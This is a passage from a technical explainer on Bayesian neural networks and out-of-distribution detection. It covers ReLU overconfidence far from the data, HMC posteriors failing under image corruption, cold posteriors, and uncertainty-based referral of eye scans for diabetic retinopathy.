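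Large classifiers may behave more like the linear model. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a Bayesian linear layer on the features of an already trained image network to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and its uncertainty became worse at picking out unfamiliar images, approaching the performance of a single network with no posterior.

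By contrast, Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained on 5,000 images or fewer and found that Bayesian scores detected foreign images better than the corresponding non-Bayesian ones. The two findings are compatible because, with few images, many settings of the weights remain plausible, and they can disagree about a foreign input. This pattern is awkward for safety, though, because the warning signal weakens as the developer collects more of the same data.

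### The priors of neural networks

A neural network also has an implicit prior over functions, because drawing its weights at random gives a random function. As the layers become infinitely wide, with the weights scaled to match, this prior becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function, the nonlinear operation that each unit applies. Researchers can therefore calculate the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network for regression.

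The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero otherwise. Its kernel depends on the angle between two inputs and on their distances from the origin. With one hidden layer, no bias terms and a suitable scale, the kernel equals x × x′ for positive numbers, so the network would reproduce the linear column of the table exactly for x = 1, 2, 3 and 10. The kernel is zero for two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, so at x = −3 the variance would stay at its prior value of 9. The variance therefore depends much more on an input's direction from the origin than on its distance from the data.

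D'Angelo and Henning calculated exact posteriors for points from two clusters in a plane. All the architectures fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data varied greatly. With an RBF kernel, uncertainty was low at the clusters and high everywhere else. With the ReLU kernel, uncertainty did not follow the clusters. On a second data set of two concentric rings, ReLU networks also failed to show high uncertainty in the empty centre and the gap between the rings.

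They attribute the RBF kernel's success to the form of the variance formula. The prior variance is the same everywhere, and each training point reduces it only nearby. The variance at x* is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the training inputs lie around x*. The ReLU kernel has neither property, so the mathematics does not tie its uncertainty to the location of the data.

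For finite-width networks, D'Angelo and Henning instead sampled the posterior with a slow but accurate method that is practical at this small scale. At moderate widths, the uncertainty already resembled that of the infinite-width network. The shorter workshop version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), adds that researchers should be precise when they tell practitioners what Bayesian networks can do for safety.

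An obvious response is to give the network a prior that resembles the RBF kernel, which periodic activation functions do. According to *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021), they make the prior the same across the whole input space, so uncertainty returns to its prior level away from the data. Other methods adjust the distribution of the weights until the network approximates a chosen Gaussian process, but only over a range of inputs specified beforehand. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) warns that such a network can be too confident or too uncertain beyond that range, and proposes trainable periodic activations as a remedy.

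*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) instead puts the prior on the distribution of the data. This is meant to keep uncertainty high in gaps between clusters, where common approximations over the weights often underestimate it. The decisive assumption is now the base distribution, which the user must supply to describe which data are possible.

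Copying the RBF kernel also doesn't solve the problem for images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to separate pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair, and tested them on pictures of clothing. RBF-like kernels classified the digits best but were no better than others at detecting clothing. Some clothing pictures were closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were. A short length scale therefore led to real digits being rejected, a long one led to clothing being accepted, and no value in between avoided both errors. With the ReLU kernel, the points with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

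### No agreed definition of "out-of-distribution"

Proving that a method detects out-of-distribution inputs requires a definition of those inputs. D'Angelo and Henning use the usual definition, based on the training distribution and its support, but find it unsatisfactory. For example, adding a little random noise to a photograph may move it outside the set of natural images, though few people would call the result unfamiliar.

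A threshold on probability density is less precise than it looks, because density depends on how the inputs are measured, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a brightness reading is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere in that range. If an engineer records the square of the reading instead, the density becomes 5 at a reading of 0.1 and 0.56 at a reading of 0.9. The inputs haven't changed, but the second reading now looks nine times as unusual as the first.

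An input can also have high density without being typical. In a standard normal distribution with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a small digit image, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about 28 units away from it. Statisticians can define typicality to account for this, but D'Angelo and Henning note that the usual definition applies to sets of inputs, not single inputs.

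Li and colleagues derive the quantity that a detector would really need. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is foreign are proportional to:

p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)

A change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. But the numerator requires a description of foreign inputs, and people want a detector because they don't have one. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, the familiar data are centred on 0 and the foreign data on 2. A detector that uses only the density of familiar data works better if its model wrongly centres them far below 0, because the modelled density then falls as x increases across both sets of data.

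Practical definitions are looser. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that most work tries to detect new kinds of object, while some also tries to detect familiar objects under new conditions. It also defines unfamiliar inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", so what counts as unfamiliar depends on the designer's aims. A 2026 introduction, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, still defines familiar data informally, by the samples and meanings that the training set implies. It adds that a training set can have holes, such as a dog breed missing from a collection of cats and dogs.

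The most important objection for safety is that a hospital needs warnings of wrong predictions, and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for those. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that the usual definition of out-of-distribution makes no reference to the network that the detector is supposed to monitor. Under that definition, a perfect detector would flag every scan from a new machine, even if the network reads them all correctly, and would pass a familiar scan that the network gets wrong.

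### Generalising well or staying uncertain

A model can predict correctly on an unfamiliar input, which also explains a trade-off that D'Angelo and Henning describe. They generated data from a repeating pattern and fitted one Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and another with a periodic kernel, which has the repetition built in. The periodic kernel had an average squared error of 0.014 on test data, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But its uncertainty stayed low arbitrarily far from the data, which made it useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

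That confidence is justified if the pattern really continues, and good predictions beyond the data always depend on some assumption like this. Data from inside the range can't test the assumption, and can even favour the more confident model. The log marginal likelihood, the standard Bayesian measure of fit, averaged −23.5 for the periodic kernel and −27.6 for the RBF kernel. On these figures, the data are about 58 times as probable under the periodic kernel, so a careful modeller who gave both kernels equal prior weight would end up with 98% of the posterior on the periodic one. The 2% left on the RBF kernel is a useful warning only if errors are harmful enough for the system to act on so small a probability.

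Li and colleagues also point out that designers usually want a classifier to work on noisy images and on scans from other hospitals, so they build and train networks to ignore such differences. The network's output is then a poor indicator that the input has changed.

### Why ReLU classifiers become certain far away

Unlike the models so far, which predict a number, a classifier predicts a probability for each class. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 100% along almost any straight line leading away from the origin.

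The proof uses the way ReLU units divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are linear functions of the input. A straight line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually reaches one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others grows without limit.

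With two classes, the probability of the first class is σ(first logit − second logit), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). If that difference is three times the distance, confidence is 95% at distance 1, 99.8% at distance 2 and 99.99% at distance 3. The theorem requires only that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in the outer region, and identical slopes are very unlikely in a trained network.

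Rescaling the outputs doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the data. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all logits by one constant. If the constant is 10, confidence reaches 95% at distance 10 instead of distance 1, but it still tends to 100% as distance grows.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be infinitely far from the origin. Hein and colleagues therefore say that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, although image networks can also be confident on meaningless inputs. The theorem applies more directly to quantities without a fixed range. They also proved that a network built from RBF units behaves differently, giving nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data.

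Their remedy for images was to train on noise as well, with a penalty for high confidence. This worked well in their tests, but it requires the developer to choose examples of unfamiliar inputs. It can also reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain on a set of unrelated images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

### The Bayesian repair and its limit

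Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, asked what happens if the weights have a normal distribution instead of single values. The difference between the logits then also has an approximately normal distribution, with some mean m and variance v. Averaging the probability over that distribution gives, to a good approximation:

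confidence ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Far out along a line, at distance t, each possible network has a logit difference that is linear in t. The mean is then roughly u × t for some slope u. Uncertainty about the slope is multiplied by t as well, so the variance is roughly c × t². Substituting these gives:

confidence ≈ σ(ut / √(1 + πct²/8))

Once t is large, the 1 under the root no longer matters and t cancels, leaving:

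confidence → σ(u / √(πc/8))

The limit is below 100% whenever c is above zero. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that uncertainty in the last layer's weights alone is enough to keep it below 100%. But the limit can still be high, as it is with a slope of 3.

| Distance t | Single network | Bayesian, c = 4 | Bayesian, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
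| Limit | 1 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A system that refers every case with confidence below 95% to a person would refer the distant inputs if c = 4 but answer them itself if c = 1. Confidence rises with distance in both columns, so the repair caps overconfidence but doesn't make uncertainty grow away from the data.

The cap arises because, far from the data, almost every network in the posterior assigns nearly all the probability to one class, depending on the sign of its logit's slope. The averaged confidence is therefore the share of networks that predict the winning class, and the posterior is uncertain there only if the slopes differ in sign. With a mean slope of 3 and a variance of 4, 93% of the slopes are positive; with a variance of 1, 99.9% are. The formula's 0.92 and 0.99 approximate these exact shares.

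In experiments, the repair often did much better than the worst case. Kristiadi and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of easily confused classes and tested them on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. They applied a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, to the last layer only. This lowered average confidence on noise from 98.9% to 50.6% for a pair of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and from 100% to 67.5% for a pair of handwritten digits. It also lowered confidence on genuine digits, from 99.9% to 79.4%.

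With all ten digits, the same method still gave an average confidence of 99.9% on noise multiplied by 2,000. Confidence was lower on real digits than on the noise in about nine comparisons out of ten, the reverse of what it should be. A Laplace approximation that covered all layers and included some of the correlations between weights reduced confidence on the noise to 55.6%. The theorem covers only two classes and doesn't determine how low the cap on confidence will be.

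The size of c also depends on the width of the prior on the weights, which the user chooses. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width to get high confidence on real images and low confidence on random noise, so some of the success on noise came from this tuning.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three authors add a Gaussian process made of infinitely many ReLU units to a trained network. This makes the variance grow with the cube of distance, so it eventually outweighs the mean and confidence falls towards 50%. With a slope of 3 and a variance of t³ at distance t, confidence is 82% at distance 10, 62% at 100 and 54% at 1,000. The addition leaves the network's average prediction unchanged and has almost no effect near the origin,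 where the authors assume the data lie.

This gives the desired limit, in which all classes are equally likely, for any number of classes. But the added uncertainty depends on distance from the origin, so the basic method would add little in a gap between two clusters or in the hole of a ring, where points are as close to the origin as the data are. The paper also describes a version that applies the Gaussian process to the network's internal representations, to improve uncertainty nearer to the data.

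### Constant uncertainty is not always high uncertainty

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same geometry. Their concern was medical prediction, where a change of hospital or patient population can make a model unreliable long before anyone notices. They proved that as one input feature becomes more and more extreme while the others stay fixed, four common measures of uncertainty approach constant values: the highest class probability, the variance between networks, the entropy of the averaged forecast and mutual information. The theorem covers single ReLU networks and groups of them, whether trained separately or drawn from an approximate posterior.

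It requires that, in the outermost region, every logit of every network responds to every feature. Ulmer and Cinà expect this to hold in most cases. In one of their two-dimensional illustrations, it failed for about 6% of the plotted points.

The theorem doesn't determine whether the constant is high or low, and a constant high uncertainty would be a good warning. Five networks might each be certain of a class at some extreme input. If all five choose the same class, confidence is 100% and mutual information is zero. If they split three to two, confidence is 60% and mutual information is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of one bit. Uncertainty is constant in both cases, but only the split would lead the system to ask for help. Ulmer and Cinà say that the link between the constant and the diversity of the networks remains to be explored.

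Their experiments suggest that diversity among an ensemble's members matters a great deal. On a data set of two interlocking crescents, ordinary ensembles had large open regions where uncertainty did not change. These regions were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ. The result is compatible with the Bayesian repair, under which uncertainty also ends up constant, but it rules out the hope that uncertainty will keep rising as inputs become stranger.

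### Evidence from real shifts

Scaling an input towards infinity is an artificial test. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested ordinary networks on eight data sets with more realistic changes, such as corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by different writers. As the inputs moved further from the training data, predictions tended towards the best constant prediction, the one to make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this constant is the frequency of each class in the training data.

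Kang and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs match the patterns in the network's weights less well, so the internal signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the network's constant terms, which were close to the best constant forecast. This is consistent with Hein and colleagues' result, because multiplying every pixel by a large number strengthens the signal, while rotation or noise weakens it. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to cause errors.

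Falling back on class frequencies is cautious only when the classes are reasonably balanced. If 99% of the training scans are healthy, the fallback is a 99% probability of "healthy". Kang and colleagues suggest changing what the network predicts, so that the fallback becomes a safe action. In their example, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on averages will abstain. With 99% healthy scans, always answering "healthy" scores +0.95 on average, so the network will give that answer instead of abstaining.

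Changes to the architecture can also prevent the runaway logits. Layer normalisation, a standard operation in current networks, rescales a layer's activity to a fixed range. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer bounds the expected output of an infinitely wide network, however far the input is from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In the paper's small experiments, plain ReLU networks continued the last local trend, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. A bounded output is safer for a controller that sets a robot arm's voltages. But the guarantee doesn't cover uncertainty, and a prediction can level off at a wrong value.

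Even when a model is more uncertain on average across an unfamiliar data set, it can still be highly confident about many individual inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. With uncertainty measures based on the logits, the threshold also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. One classifier's uncertainty on pictures of striped textures was indistinguishable from its uncertainty on familiar images. These were single networks, with no averaging over a posterior. Approximating the exact posterior well takes far more computation for photographs than for clusters of points in a plane, but it allows a direct test of whether such averaging helps.

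## A near-exact posterior on corrupted photographs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled the posterior of an image classifier using far more computation than any practical system could use. They wanted to see how a Bayesian network behaves when its posterior is approximated as accurately as possible, not to propose a method for everyday use.

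### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples a network's weights from their posterior distribution. Averaging the predictions of the sampled networks approximates the predictive distribution.

The method treats the current weights w as the position of a ball on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. The height of the landscape is:

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

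Each round has four steps:

1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum m from a normal distribution, with one component per weight.
2. Let the ball roll for a fixed time. The computer simulates this in many tiny steps, each of which adjusts the momentum to the local slope and moves the weights a little.
3. Compare the total energy, U(w) + |m|²/2, at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, e^(start − end)), and otherwise return to the old ones.
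4. Record the weights and begin again with a new push.

If the simulation of the rolling ball were exact, it would conserve energy and the sampler would accept every move. The third step corrects for the errors from simulating the roll in finite time steps. In the long run, the samples follow the exact posterior, but no theorem guarantees that a run of any particular length is long enough.

The slope depends on every training image, so each tiny step requires a full pass through the data. Izmailov and colleagues used 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10 and took 70,248 steps per sample. They ran three chains from different starting points, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The three chains required about 61 million passes through the data (3 × 290 × 70,248), compared with 500 for the ordinary training of one network. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's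 TPU chips.

They also changed the network, a standard 20-layer design, to give it a clear Bayesian interpretation. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch, and left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image.

### Better on clean photographs

The comparison included several methods that need less computation. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, 50 in this case. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent normal distribution to each weight. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a sampler that estimates the slope from small batches of images and skips the correction step.

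| Method | Accuracy on clean photographs | Average accuracy on corrupted photographs | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |

On clean photographs, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble and about six percentage points more accurate than a single network. The single network was very overconfident, while HMC was slightly underconfident, with accuracy a little above its confidence. The ensemble and mean-field inference had the best calibration.

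The networks HMC sampled were often overconfident individually, and its good calibration came from averaging their predictions. For some photographs, a chain moved back and forth between networks that gave the correct class a probability near 100% and others that gave it almost none.

HMC was also slightly better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images. Given one familiar photograph and one picture of a house number, HMC was more confident about the familiar one 88% of the time, against 85% for the ensemble. A specialised detector reached 99%.

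### Worse on corrupted ones

The corrupted photographs come from CIFAR-10-C, which adds blur, fog, noise and other damage to the ordinary test images at five levels of intensity. HMC lost more accuracy than any other method in the table and ended up as accurate as a single network.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports the worst result. It compares the Bayesian average with a maximum a posteriori (MAP) network, which uses the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights approximates this setting. On the heaviest pixelation, which left the images clearly recognisable, the Bayesian average scored 44% and the MAP network 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than five points better on clean images.

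Low accuracy would be less dangerous if confidence fell with it. A system that was right 44% of the time and reported 44% confidence could refer most of these images to a person. In the original experiment, HMC had lower calibration error on some kinds of corruption and higher error on others. The follow-up measured calibration on a smaller network, where the Bayesian version was better calibrated than the MAP network on average but much worse than an ensemble at high corruption intensities. It was also worse calibrated than the MAP network on the heaviest pixelation and one kind of noise, which are among the images where the system most needs reliable uncertainty.

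Izmailov and colleagues argue against using Bayesian uncertainty only to detect damaged images, without relying on the predictions. They say a good measure of uncertainty shouldn't indicate near-total ignorance about a picture that is only slightly unusual and easy to recognise. A single method can also improve both detection and accuracy, as ensembles do.

### Weights that training leaves random

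The follow-up traces the problem to weights that have no effect on the training data. In a standard set of handwritten digits, for example, the pixels in the corners are always black and have the value 0. In a network whose first layer connects every pixel to every unit, the weight on a corner pixel is always multiplied by zero. The training data are then equally probable whatever the value of that weight, so Bayes' rule leaves its distribution unchanged:

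p(weight | D) = p(weight)

The usual prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. In the MAP network, the pixel's weight is set to its most probable value, zero, so the network ignores the pixel. Each network in the Bayesian average has a random weight drawn from the prior, which affects its output only when the corner of an image isn't black.

Suppose the task is to distinguish a 1 from a 7, the prior on the corner pixel's weight has a standard deviation of 4, and a white pixel has the value 1. In a model that adds up its weighted inputs, a clean image might give the right digit a score of 3, or a probability of 95%. If the corner turns white, the MAP model still gives 95%. The Bayesian models' scores now spread around 3 with a standard deviation of 4, and their average probability falls to about 75%. The answer is still right, and the lower confidence is a useful warning. Izmailov and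 colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where the shift leaves the average prediction unchanged but increases the uncertainty.

A hidden layer can turn the same randomness into a confident error. Suppose the network has 100 ReLU units. Each receives 0 from the rest of the image if the digit is a 1 and 2 if it is a 7, plus its own random weight times the corner pixel. The score for "7" is:

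score = 3 × (average output of the units − 1)

On clean images, the score is −3 for a 1 and +3 for a 7, so the right answer has a probability of 95% in both cases. Turning the corner white raises the input to about half of the units and lowers it for the other half. But ReLU units return zero for negative inputs, so in an image of a 1 only the increases affect the output. The average output rises from 0 to about 1.6, and the score from −3 to about +1.8.

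| Probability of the correct digit | Clean image | White corner, MAP network | White corner, Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a 1 | 95% | 95% | 16% |
| Image of a 7 | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The Bayesian average now gives the 1 an 84% probability of being a 7. More than 99% of the sampled networks make the same mistake, so there is little disagreement to reveal it.

Constant pixels are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. The MAP network sets that difference to zero, while the posterior leaves it random. Any corruption that makes the two pixels unequal then lets the random difference affect the predictions. The same reasoning applies to any fixed linear relationship between pixels.

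Convolutional networks, the usual kind for photographs, apply the same small filter across the whole image. A black corner is harmless to them because the filter's weights also act on other parts of the image. But the same problem arises if a linear relationship holds in every small patch.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation on digits. When they added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, the MAP network was very robust but the Bayesian average was not. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation. The theory also explains why Bayesian networks performed fairly well on shifted and rotated digits, since these changes largely preserve the relationships within small patches. The evidence is less direct for the pixelated photographs because these tests used small networks and simpler images.

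The explanation also applies to methods that take less computation than HMC, which do better on corrupted images partly because they approximate the posterior less faithfully. An ensemble averages several approximate MAP networks, each of which has suppressed the irrelevant weights. Mean-field inference treats weights as independent, so it can't fully represent a posterior in which only a particular combination of weights is random. On digits with heavy random noise, it scored 62.5%, compared with 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for the MAP network.

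Small training sets leave more weights undetermined. With 50 training digits, HMC scored 53.4% on ordinary test images and the MAP network scored 66.4%. With 1,000, both scored about 90%. Raina and Schmah found that Bayesian scores detect foreign images well after training on few examples, but the same undetermined weights can make predictions on familiar images less accurate.

Realizability doesn't prevent this failure. The robust MAP network is one of the candidate models, so a good model was available. But many other candidates fit the training data equally well and behave differently once the corner turns white, and the prior gives them most of the weight.

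### A prior based on covariance

The follow-up's main remedy is to change the prior on the first layer. Izmailov and colleagues calculate the covariance matrix Σ of the training inputs, which describes how much the pixels vary and how they vary together. They then draw the weights of each first-layer unit from:

weights ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Weights can be large in directions where the training images vary a lot, but the prior variance is only ε in directions where they don't vary at all. In the one-pixel example, reducing the standard deviation from 4 to 0.04 would keep the probability of the correct digit at 95% for an image of a 1 with a white corner.

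The new prior recovered much of the lost accuracy in some tests. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy on digits with random noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10, it made a small Bayesian network competitive with an ensemble, and it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched the ensemble's calibration. But that network was still less accurate than a MAP network on images with altered contrast. Izmailov and colleagues tested the prior only on smaller networks, so we don't know how much of the 25-point gap on pixelated images it would close.

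It also did little for digits with fog or increased brightness. These changes shift the average pixel value, which shifts a filter's output in proportion to the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior, which keeps that sum close to zero, greatly improved accuracy on both but didn't help with random noise.

Neither prior is a general solution. In another test, ten added pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not afterwards. The covariance prior lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, because those pixels varied widely in training and the prior therefore allowed them large weights.

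The covariance prior assumes that whatever didn't vary in training won't matter later. That is sensible for the black corners of digit images, but the training data can't distinguish such regions from ones that will matter later. If a lesion appeared in a part of the retina that looked the same in every training scan, a network with this prior might ignore it and still make a confident prediction.

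*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) starts from the same problem but takes a nearly opposite approach. If an input feature never changes in training, its effect is indistinguishable from that of a constant term, so its coefficient could be large or small. The paper proposes a prior that adapts to each new input and increases uncertainty when that input is far from the training data. In its experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration under shift. A safety monitor might need that extra uncertainty, but a classifier of slightly noisy images would often do better to ignore the noise.

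### Did the sampler cover the posterior?

HMC might have performed badly because it missed important parts of the posterior. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, had already argued that HMC would hardly mix in a network of this type, meaning that its chains would get stuck in a few of the probable regions.

Izmailov and colleagues checked mixing with R-hat, a statistic that compares the variation across all chains with the variation within each one. A value near 1 means that separate chains look alike. For the predicted probabilities on clean test images, about 91% of R-hat values were below 1.1. But some weights had very high R-hat values, so the chains were sampling different distributions of weights. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that predictions matter more, because many settings of the weights represent the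 same function.

However, similar predictions don't prove that the chains visited each region in the right proportion. A region's posterior probability depends on its volume as well as on how well its networks fit the data. Simple functions, which tend to generalise well, may correspond to far more settings of the weights than complicated functions do. If the chains spent too little time in the large regions that produce simple functions, the average would rely too heavily on networks that generalise badly.

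The chains also agreed less on corrupted photographs, where one chain chose the same class as the other two combined 86% of the time, compared with 94% on clean ones. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) re-examined the published samples in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* and concluded that even inference with an impractical amount of computation doesn't represent the posterior faithfully. The 44% is therefore better read as the score of an unusually careful approximation than of the exact posterior.

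The argument about constant pixels follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't depend on the sampler, so even a perfect sampler would draw the corner pixel's weight from the prior. Better sampling might change how much accuracy a Bayesian network loses on a given corruption, but exact inference alone does not give good behaviour under distribution shift.

### Cold posteriors

A related debate concerns whether the standard posterior is the best one to use even without a shift. Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks often predicted better with a "cold" posterior, which raises the usual one to a power:

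p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T), with T < 1

T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. If one model has a posterior probability of 75% and another 25%, cooling to T = 0.5 changes these to 90% and 10%. Cooling concentrates the posterior on the best-fitting models, so it understates the uncertainty by design. If cooling improves predictions, something must be wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the approximation.

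Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect largely to data augmentation. Using Wenzel's code on CIFAR-10, they found that cooling to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without it. This may be because altered copies of an image provide some extra evidence that the ordinary posterior doesn't account for.

Later work points to additional causes. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) left out augmentation and still found that cooling helped substantially with mean-field inference. Results were mixed for Laplace approximations, and the benefit was weaker for methods that train a group of networks and push them apart. Changing the approximation had a much larger effect than switching between four simple families of priors. They didn't test HMC, so their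 results are compatible with its good performance at T = 1 on clean data. *Priors Matter* (2025) also found that colder posteriors went with better performance in Bayesian Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions by trial and error.

Cooling moves the Bayesian average towards the robust MAP network, but it has not consistently improved results on corrupted images. In the original study, a temperature of 0.001 made HMC about as robust to random noise on digits as ordinary training. The follow-up tested more kinds of corruption and found that cooling helped with some types of noise, made results worse for brightness and stripes, and did not significantly improve results on average. Cooling also reduces the disagreement between networks, the signal that should reveal an unfamiliar input.

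## Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations: referring uncertain eye scans

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes far too much computation for everyday use, so practical systems need approximations that take less. Screening for diabetic retinopathy is a realistic test of these approximations. The disease is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors can often prevent the blindness if they find the damage in time, but health services don't have enough specialist time to check every photograph. A network could classify the clear cases and refer the most uncertain ones to a doctor.

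Doctors grade the disease as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). Guidelines recommend that patients at grade 2 or above see a specialist, so the network usually estimates the probability that a scan falls in that range.

### Four affordable methods

Monte Carlo dropout builds on a common training technique. At every training step, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all units are on once training is over. Monte Carlo dropout continues the random switching in use:

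1. Run the scan through the network with some units switched off at random, and record the probability of disease.
2. Repeat this many times with new random selections.
3. Take the average probability as the prediction and the spread of the probabilities as a measure of disagreement.

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximates variational inference, so each pass with dropout on acts like a draw from an approximate posterior. The method needs only one trained network. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues ran 100 passes per scan in less than 200 milliseconds.

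A deep ensemble of five networks requires five training runs, each from a different random starting point, and every scan has to go through all five. Running them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. The normal distribution that it fits around the weights has this covariance:

Σ = (βH + I/σ₀²)⁻¹

H is the matrix of curvatures of the average training loss, β sets how strongly the data count, σ₀² is the prior variance and I is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature λ, the variance is 1/(βλ + 1/σ₀²). Where the curvature is high, a small change in the weights would make the model fit the data much worse, so the variance is low. Where the curvature is zero, the variance stays at its prior value.

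For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries and would fill about four terabytes, so practical versions of the Laplace approximation keep only part of it, such as the last layer or the few directions with the highest curvature.

Distance-aware methods replace a network's last layer with a Gaussian process. The earlier layers turn each scan into a list of numbers, its features, and a kernel compares these with reference points that represent the training data. Uncertainty rises with distance from those points, and estimating it takes a single pass through the network. But the distance is between features, and a network that has learned only to separate healthy from diseased eyes might give an unfamiliar scan the same features as a healthy one. As Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) note in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a comparison of uncertainty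 methods for engineering simulations, the Gaussian process then has no distance to measure.

| Method | Training | Passes per scan | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | 5 to 100 in the eye-scan studies | Random units switched off |
| Deep ensemble | One network per member | One per member | Different random starting points |
| Laplace approximation | One network, then a curvature calculation | One per sampled network | Normal distribution around the trained weights |
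| Gaussian-process last layer | One network | One | Distance between features |

### Entropy or disagreement

A referral system has to compare a single number with its threshold. That number can be the entropy of the averaged forecast or the disagreement between the individual forecasts.

On a scan at the border between mild and moderate disease, all five members of an ensemble might give a probability of 55%. The entropy is 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of one bit, but the mutual information is zero because the members do not disagree. On a scan with a strange artefact, three members might give 95% and two might give 5%. The entropy is almost the same, at 0.98 bits, but the mutual information is 0.69 bits.

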